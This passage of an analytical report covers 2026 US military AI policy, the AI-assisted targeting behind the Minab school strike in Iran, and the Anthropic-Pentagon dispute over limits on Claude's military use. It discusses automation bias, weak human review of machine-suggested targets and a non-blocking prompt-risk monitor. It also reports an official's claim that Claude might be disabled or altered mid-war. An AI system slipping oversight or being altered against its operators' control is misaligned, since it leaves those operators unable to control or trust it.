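- Accountability: commanders and agency heads remain responsible for keeping the use of AI within the law, including the laws on privacy and civil liberties.

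The assurance pillar is stricter than anything in Hegseth's memo. It comes from the president, so a board that answers to Hegseth presumably cannot waive it. But the pillar does not specify how much testing is enough, and a board could waive a particular test while still requiring others.

Most of the memorandum's other orders carry deadlines. By September 3, officials were to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, modeled where appropriate on M-25-21, the budget office's memo for civilian agencies. They also had to write a classified annex and a plan for more computing power that included an AI test range. By October 3, they were to speed up the purchase of new models, draft a strategy for managing risk and submit standard methods for testing. Trump gave agencies the same 120 days to speed up buying and develop the testing methods, and did not tell them to finish the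 methods first.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expected the four pillars to become contract requirements that would bind vendors. But the memorandum, like Trump's order of June 2, ends with a clause that denies anyone an enforceable right under it. A soldier hurt by a system that an agency failed to test could not sue for a breach of NSPM-11, which leaves enforcement to the president and his officials.

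Opinions of the memorandum differ mainly over whether that is enough. EPIC argued that it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* defends the policy, arguing that it bases security on "operational effectiveness rather than compliance" and does not neglect it. That aim is reasonable, since a system can pass every item on a checklist and still fail in combat, but the military has to test a system to know whether it is effective.

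### The rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's most detailed rule of this kind is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

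The directive requires testers to check the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and show that the weapon stays within the area and time its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator. Testers must repeat the tests after significant changes. For most autonomous weapons, senior officials review the design before formal development and the finished weapon before troops receive it. Some systems are exempt from these reviews, such as supervised defenses that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or base, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

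The retesting rule fits poorly with monthly model updates. If a weapon relied on a commercial model that changed every 30 days, testers would hardly finish one round of tests before the next began. The department could freeze the version inside the weapon, but then troops would be using the kind of old model Hegseth wants to get rid of.

Directive 3000.09 is binding within the department but is not a statute. Hegseth's memo does not mention the directive, but on a plain reading, the Barrier Removal Board could waive parts of it. Hegseth can also rewrite it, and NSPM-11 told him to do so by September 3, 2026. There is no clear public evidence that he met the deadline, so it is unclear what, if anything, has changed. Crowell & Moring had warned that the update might radically change the American approach to AI in war. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan,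 2026) called for a more modest revision because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition matters because a weapon that falls outside it avoids the senior reviews.

While the directive's status was unclear, the Pentagon began building an organization to use these weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and by early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for setting it up, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

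Congress could write some limits on military AI into law, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

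### A smaller testing office

The Pentagon already has one testing requirement set by statute. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The office oversees tests in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions, and it reports to both Congress and the secretary. A major weapons program cannot enter full production until it has gone through this testing.

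Hegseth cannot abolish the office, but in May 2025 he cut its staff by about half, from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Operational testing continued because the armed services have their own test organizations, but fewer independent people were left to check the services' results just as the department was buying much more software that behaves unpredictably. The production rule was written with ships and missiles in mind, so it does not usually cover a chatbot or planning agent that the Pentagon rents from a vendor.

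### What the auditors found

*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 14, 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is the best outside evidence on how the Pentagon follows its own guidance. GAO reviewed the department's policies and surveyed ten of its organizations about one AI project each, such as automatic target recognition. The organizations included the five armed services within the department, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command. Officials at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) counted 378 AI uses across the department in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so ten projects chosen this way cannot represent the whole.

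The guidance consists mainly of the ethical principles, six "tenets" from a 2021 memo, and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were something the department had "signaled that should be implemented," but not a formal instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The tenets therefore do not meet the definition of a binding standard.

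Most of the ten teams had at least begun to follow the tenets. Nine organizations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or started to, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). But four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and the other three did not know. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these gaps.

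Six respondents said they had identified risks in using their system in the field, and four said they had not. NPR reported the six as a warning sign, but finding risks is part of a careful team's job. The four that found none may be more worrying, unless their systems are harmless.

The survey ran from June to August 2025, months before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused the gaps. Nor can the survey show whether they have narrowed or widened under the strategy. It does show that the department was following its guidance inconsistently even while its leaders still officially supported that guidance.

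Some of the problems began under Biden. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four organizations told the auditors that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. For example, the Air Force had trouble learning what others were doing while it built its own oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the auditors' report. The Air Force also said vendors did not share enough about their models' data and workings, and the Marine Corps said it could not use the responsible AI tools on classified networks.

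By February 2026, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks from the 2022 plan were still unfinished. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the reorganization moved the CDAO in August 2025 from the deputy secretary's direct supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering. The same under secretary set up the board that waives requirements, so one official is now in charge of both removing barriers and supervising the people who promote safeguards.

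The shortage goes beyond one division. GAO had earlier recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce, but the department had not finished that work by September 2025. Without knowing how many AI specialists it has, the department will find it hard to assign enough of them to testing.

The auditors recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs, and they suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations. The department agreed with both recommendations in an email, but a spokesperson for the auditors told NPR that it had not carried them out as of October 22. Agreeing commits the department to little, because the auditors can publish their findings and return later but cannot penalize anyone.

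### The case for speed

Supporters argue first that the Pentagon buys technology too slowly. It plans its budgets about two years ahead, and a large weapons program can take a decade or more. A language model bought on that schedule would be several generations old before anyone used it. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years." *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that he meant the new command to address an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology. The federal government as a whole is still learning how to buy AI. Agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which urged them to collect the lessons of past purchases and apply them to later ones.

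Slow buying also leaves soldiers with worse tools than they have at home. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and to national security staff. If the gap remains, some staff will probably paste official documents into personal chatbot accounts, which is itself a security risk. An approved portal such as GenAI.mil reduces that temptation, even if the model in it has flaws.

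Supporters point to the war in Ukraine, where drone makers on both sides change their software and radio links within weeks as the other side learns to jam them. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the satellite-guided American Excalibur artillery shell hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only about 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia adapted its jamming. A military that needed a year to approve a software fix would have spent that year firing shells that mostly missed. Supporters add that better AI could make strikes more precise, so delay may lead to civilian deaths as well as military ones.

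Hegseth's answer is continuous field experiments, in which troops try a system, report back within days and get an update. Done well, this is a form of testing, and perhaps a better one than a long trial on a test range. Years of development and testing did not protect the Excalibur shell from new jamming. The Pentagon also still issues written procedures. Its chief information officer approved guidance on AI-assisted software development that took effect on September 8, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

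But Ukraine's method works because its drone crews find out quickly whether they hit the target. Fast feedback is much less useful when users cannot see the failures. An officer who asks an AI agent to compare two plans may never learn that the agent overlooked a better one, and errors from many intelligence and targeting tools can look exactly like correct answers until someone investigates.

### Testing and trust

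Critics of the strategy can argue on grounds of speed alone that skipping tests slows real adoption, because people will not rely on a system they have no reason to trust. The Pentagon made this argument itself in its 2022 plan, which presented responsible AI as a way to speed adoption by overcoming hesitation. The auditors agreed that the department should develop AI responsibly "so that warfighters can quickly and confidently adopt it."

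GenAI.mil is some evidence against a simple version of this claim. More than a million people began using it within six months, most of them after Hegseth declared war on blockers. But trying a chatbot for a memo takes little trust because the user can read the result and throw it away, while a pilot or a battery commander cannot review and reject the output of a system that acts in seconds.

Too much trust in a machine can be as harmful as too little. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. The Patriot had been in service for almost two decades, yet its makers and users had not prepared it well enough for a sky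 full of friendly aircraft. Good testing shows users when to believe a machine as well as whether it works, so it partly protects against automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

Frequent updates make that kind of knowledge harder to keep. A crew that has learned where one model makes mistakes may, a month later, get a new model that makes different ones. Commercial developers face the same problem, but their customers can usually wait for others to find the faults, while Hegseth wants the armed forces to be among the first users.

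No published study compares how quickly troops adopt well-tested and poorly tested AI, so the claim that testing speeds adoption rests mostly on reasoning and a few accidents. The opposing claim, that the Pentagon's testing rules have deprived it of an advantage in AI, has no better published evidence. Hegseth's memo gives no example of a useful system that a test delayed. The stronger evidence for moving faster concerns budgets, contracts and network approvals, all of which the department could shorten without waiving any test of how a weapon performs.

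## AI-assisted targeting in Iran and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth's strategy memo. American forces used AI heavily to plan their strikes. On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. Many critics immediately blamed AI. The errors known so far began with people and an old database, but it is still unclear how much the software, or the speed it allowed, contributed.

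### From data to a proposed target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, grew out of that work and is now the military's main targeting software. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how it worked there, based on a talk in March by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, covered the human reviews around it. The steps are roughly these:

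1. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects that may be military, and Maven can suggest possible targets and help staff rank them.
3. Targeting officers decide whether to nominate a target, and are supposed to confirm from several kinds of intelligence that it is a lawful one.
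4. Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike and proposes a direction of attack and a choice of munitions.
5. Military lawyers review the target, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.

This sequence best suits a moving target, such as a missile launcher on a truck. A fixed site usually enters the process much earlier, when analysts add it to a list that Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, has built up over decades. According to Albergotti, reviewers check each of these fixed targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they are supposed to have the target checked with software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

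Reports differ on how the military used language models. Albergotti reported that Maven used models such as Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over its military use, to scan and summarize documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a much larger role, with Claude suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A poor summary might hide a warning from an officer, but a model that proposes targets also determines what the officer looks at in the first place. The public evidence does not settle which account is more accurate, and both could be partly right if officers used the model for different tasks.

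The software lets planners click and drag through work that used to take hours or days. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of CSET found that an army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match one that had needed about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller cell also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

The campaign in Iran covered about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Even if only one strike in a thousand hit the wrong building, that would be 13 strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets, and insisted that humans approved the strike on the school, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

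### The strike on the school

The school building once belonged to a neighboring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It was fenced off at some point between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the watchtowers beside it were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school had also had an online presence for years, and Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses.

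The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the armed forces develop targets, still labeled the building as military when it passed its data to CENTCOM. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts that officers there used the data to set the coordinates for the strike, reportedly without checking it against recent images.

The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reported that at least one American analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody corrected the entry.

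CENTCOM had another chance to catch the error, because the Pentagon's target-development software carried alerts that some intelligence on Iran was badly out of date and needed rechecking. The New Arab reported in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) that senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes anyway, according to three people who spoke to CNN. Cohen wrote in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that two of these sources attributed the decision to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

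Rechecking the target would probably have revealed the school. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite image from December 1, 2025, three months before the strike, that shows the walled-off school with people standing in front of it. American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

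February 28 was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) established that bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. and that school staff in Minab then called parents to collect their children. Some families were still on their way when the missiles hit. Just Security puts the attack between about 10:00 and 10:45 and describes three strikes, the second hitting a prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils. The Associated Press could not confirm how many missiles hit the school itself.

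Airwars, a London group that documents civilian deaths in war, has the most careful count of the dead. It identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and estimates that between 157 and 168 people were killed and between 95 and 111 injured. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156, including 120 pupils. Iranian state media have given higher numbers, including one of 168 children and 14 adults. Outsiders could do little to check these figures because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, and because many of the bodies were unrecognizable. Iran's government used the deaths for propaganda, but Airwars' count is close enough to the official ones to rule out large-scale invention.

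### Old data or too much haste

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who build target lists. They said analysts missed small changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it. Earlier cases support this explanation. In 1999, long before Maven existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after planners reportedly relied on an outdated map. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old.

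Critics of AI targeting blame the pace of operations for the failure to check the old database entry. They argue that once software can turn a list of sites into a strike plan within minutes, confirming that each site is still what the list describes becomes the slowest step, and a commander in a hurry is tempted to skip it. Just Security raised another possibility, that Maven or a similar tool took in the old DIA label and passed it on with "a false aura of analytical confidence." Officials have said an AI system is unlikely to have caused the error.

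The two explanations can both be true, since a wrong entry does no harm until somebody acts on it without checking. They disagree about whether the same officers would have caught the mistake if they had planned the strikes more slowly, by hand. Some fairly specific facts would help settle that:

- How the building got onto the first day's plan. If officers copied it from an old list, AI had little to do with choosing it. If Maven suggested it or moved it up the ranking, AI had more.
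- How long CENTCOM had to check its targets. Suppose that comparing one site with a recent image takes an analyst an hour. A thousand sites would then need 125 eight-hour shifts, which a modest team could manage in a few weeks but not overnight.
- How officers treated the same warnings elsewhere. If they bypassed them as often for strikes planned without Maven, the software's speed was probably not the reason.
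- What the reviewers saw. A screen that showed the building's label but not the age of the image behind it would make the error much harder to catch.

The argument from tempo is weaker for a fixed site such as a school. CENTCOM had kept its target list for decades, so it could have done most of the checking before the war. The time pressure came at least partly from commanders who chose to strike so many places on the first day, though they might not have tried to hit so many without software that made the planning possible.

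The military's own investigation should answer some of these questions, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it as of early December 2026. A general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version in April, and CENTCOM kept it. In a July letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), about two dozen Democratic senators asked for the complete report and an unclassified version by July 20. CNN found that the Pentagon had also not ordered the usual full review by DIA analysts. An official told the network that the outside investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures that went back years.

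According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections, and that the report blamed flawed intelligence, old images and an overreliance on AI. If that account is right, the officials who told Semafor in March that AI was not to blame were at least partly wrong. "Overreliance" could mean, for example, that officers trusted a machine's suggestion, or that they assumed the software had already done a check that nobody had done.

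### Approval without checking

Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation too readily, is the main reason to doubt that human approval makes a system safe.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, shows how strong the effect can be. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Like imagery analysts, the radiologists were trained to read the kind of images they were given, and they did not face the time pressure of preparing for a war.

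The experiment cannot show what happened at CENTCOM, and automation bias does not explain one part of the Minab story. The software reportedly warned officers that the data was old, and they overrode the warning. Automation bias could explain an earlier step, if reviewers saw a military label in an official system and assumed it was correct.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told Semafor that the military could become too dependent on machine output and cut short "critical human review." He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence. He considered a shortage of skilled people the deeper problem. He said targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find anyone to do the work.

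### The case for greater precision

The military and its supporters argue that AI can protect civilians, and the Minab strike gives them a good example. Software could have compared the 2013 and 2016 images of the building and detected the new fence and entrances. A web search would have found the school, and an AI model can search for every site on a list of thousands, which no team of analysts could do in a day. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, with any mismatch referred to a person.

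Software can also help planners choose a smaller weapon or a safer angle of attack. If it does this well, a commander could destroy the same military target with less harm to people nearby.

According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old for AI, and today's models are probably much better. The figures also measure whether software can recognize an object, such as a vehicle, not whether it can work out that a former barracks is now a school.

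A larger number of strikes can also outweigh greater precision. If software halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong place but let commanders carry out three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes would rise by half. Albergotti, who thinks AI would probably have avoided the Minab error, similarly warned that automation could make deadly errors "at scale." The argument for precision is therefore strongest for tools that check targets and much weaker for tools that mainly produce more of them. The military had plenty of tools for producing targets at the time of the Minab strike, but it is unclear whether anyone used a tool to check them.

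### Civilian-harm rules and the staff to carry them out

Armed forces already had a binding duty under the law of war to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, as Anzalone reported in *UN Report* (2026). The State Department did not consider the mission's report credible. Just Security thought a war-crimes case was unlikely to succeed without evidence of intent. It saw a court-martial for dereliction of duty as more realistic, since that charge requires only that someone negligently failed to perform a known duty.

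Congress had also ordered the Pentagon to work on preventing such mistakes. A 2018 law required it to put a senior civilian official in charge of a policy on civilian casualties, and a later law required it to set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Pentagon issued the policy, Instruction 3000.17, in December 2023. To carry it out, the Pentagon relied on a 2022 action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025.

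In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) reported that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by that deadline. It had made real progress at first. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, hired dedicated staff, and nearly finished a system for managing data on civilian harm. But even then, fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge had not assigned responsibility for specific actions to offices until December 2024.

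The department then scaled back this work. In February 2025 two senior officials separately proposed major changes to the program. Hegseth had not announced a decision on either proposal by April 2026, but the department's offices acted as if he had. They stopped funding the data system, stopped holding committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the staff. An official at one combatant command told the inspectors that the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025, almost a year before the war.

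Wes Bryant, who led a branch of the protection center, told the Associated Press that Hegseth's cuts to the center stopped its work on updating no-strike lists, the Pentagon's records of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. An accurate list might well have saved the school. But nobody has shown that the center would have checked Minab before the strike, and the target database had been wrong for about ten years, under presidents of both parties.

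The inspector general concluded that the department might not be complying with a policy that federal law requires, and recommended a plan to fix this. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the plan was necessary. The inspector general can list the recommendation as unresolved and ask again, but cannot fine the department or restore the jobs. The law therefore met only part of the definition of a binding standard, because it imposed a duty without a penalty. Senators later tried to add a penalty through a draft of the annual defense bill, which would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he hands over the Minab investigation and other overdue reports, according to the Florida radio station WOKV.

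A new statute on military AI could easily fail the same way unless Congress also funded staff to carry it out and gave someone the power to enforce it. A narrower rule would need less funding and less enforcement power. For fixed sites, the targeting software could withhold coordinates until an analyst had confirmed the target from a recent image, and it could record the name of any commander who overrode the block. Crews chasing a mobile launcher would need an exemption, because the launcher may be gone in minutes. The building in Minab had stood there for more than a decade, and a check would have delayed the strike by perhaps an hour.

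## Anthropic and the Pentagon: limits set by contract

Congress has passed no law on whether the armed forces may let AI choose human targets, and the laws on surveillance of Americans predate the AI models that could now carry it out. From 2024, Anthropic filled part of that gap with its terms of service, which barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for either purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company lift both bans. When it refused in February 2026, he declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. Two federal courts have since disagreed on whether he could do so.

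Most of the public evidence about the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She decided the case without a trial because the two sides agreed on nearly all the facts that mattered.

### A promise the supplier could not check

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret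 facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

Both prohibitions depended on the customer keeping its word. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do. Claude Gov had a tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not block anything. Once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not change it or switch it off. It could only supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use.

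If a Pentagon office had used Claude to monitor Americans on a large scale, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a whistleblower or a newspaper. It could then have complained, gone to court or stopped supplying new models.

### From negotiation to blacklist

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon asked for an any-lawful-use clause to replace the company's own restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. From early December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's January strategy made the clause standard, which left them little room to compromise.

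On February 24 Amodei met Hegseth. According to Lin's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." He still gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

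Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They are not strictly incompatible, because a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but it is odd to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and went further, telling every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day, and the military was reportedly still using Claude in its targeting software.

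The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk, dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never signed it.

### Who should set the limits

The government's case rests on democratic control of the armed forces. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and officers answer to both, but nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepted that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but objected to a company that becomes part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

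A supplier's restrictions could also interfere with military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander whose base is under drone attack cannot wait for a company's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. And "mass surveillance" has no agreed definition, so military lawyers would have to guess how a supplier might interpret it. If every supplier wrote its own restrictions, the lawyers would have to do this for each model.

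Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control, given the harm a mistake could cause. He based this judgment on how the company's models behave and fail in testing, which a developer is likely to know more about than its customer.

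Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was partly legal. Federal agencies have bought Americans' location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. The work of reading such records long limited what anyone could do with them, but an AI model removes most of that work. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for this. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

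His argument about weapons seems stronger than his argument about surveillance. It depends on whether a model is reliable enough for a task, which is a technical question, and the Pentagon has cut the staff of the office that would check the answer independently. A software company has no special authority on the political question of whether surveillance law is out of date, even if it is right.

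The government's answer that it would stay within the law offers little reassurance about autonomous weapons, because the main rule on them, Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's own policy. A contract clause that allows every lawful use therefore leaves the department bound mostly by limits it can change itself.

Calling Anthropic's power a "veto" also overstates it. The company could refuse permission for a use, but it could not stop one that was already under way. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but Lin found nothing in the government's files to explain how. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden from its users.

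### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude risky suppliers. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each law separately, because Congress required challenges under the newer one to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
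| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures for the time being | April 8: declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |
| Supply-chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Can include openly refusing a contract term |
| Why the government acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of the clause |

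Two of Lin's three main grounds were the First and Fifth Amendments. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for what it said on public questions. As evidence, she cited Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's memo, which counted Anthropic's conduct "through the press" as part of the risk. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before imposing such a heavy penalty.

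Her third ground was the procurement statute, which Congress wrote to deal with adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems. She ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description. Hegseth also had to find that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed which alternatives he had considered. And the statute gave him no power to make defense contractors drop Anthropic from work unrelated to the military.

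Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor, and her March order had not required it to use Claude. Anthropic could therefore win all its remaining claims and still have no influence over how the military uses AI.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

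In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, upheld the designation. The 2018 act covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its operation. Katsas gave both words their broad dictionary meanings, under which "manipulate" can mean "control" and "deny" can mean "decline to grant." On that reading, a supplier could be a risk because of what it does, whatever its motives. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, an industry group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that this turns a defense against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors.

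Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the act as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable would count as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argued that the congressional debates suggest a different kind of threat from the one Katsas inferred from dictionary definitions.

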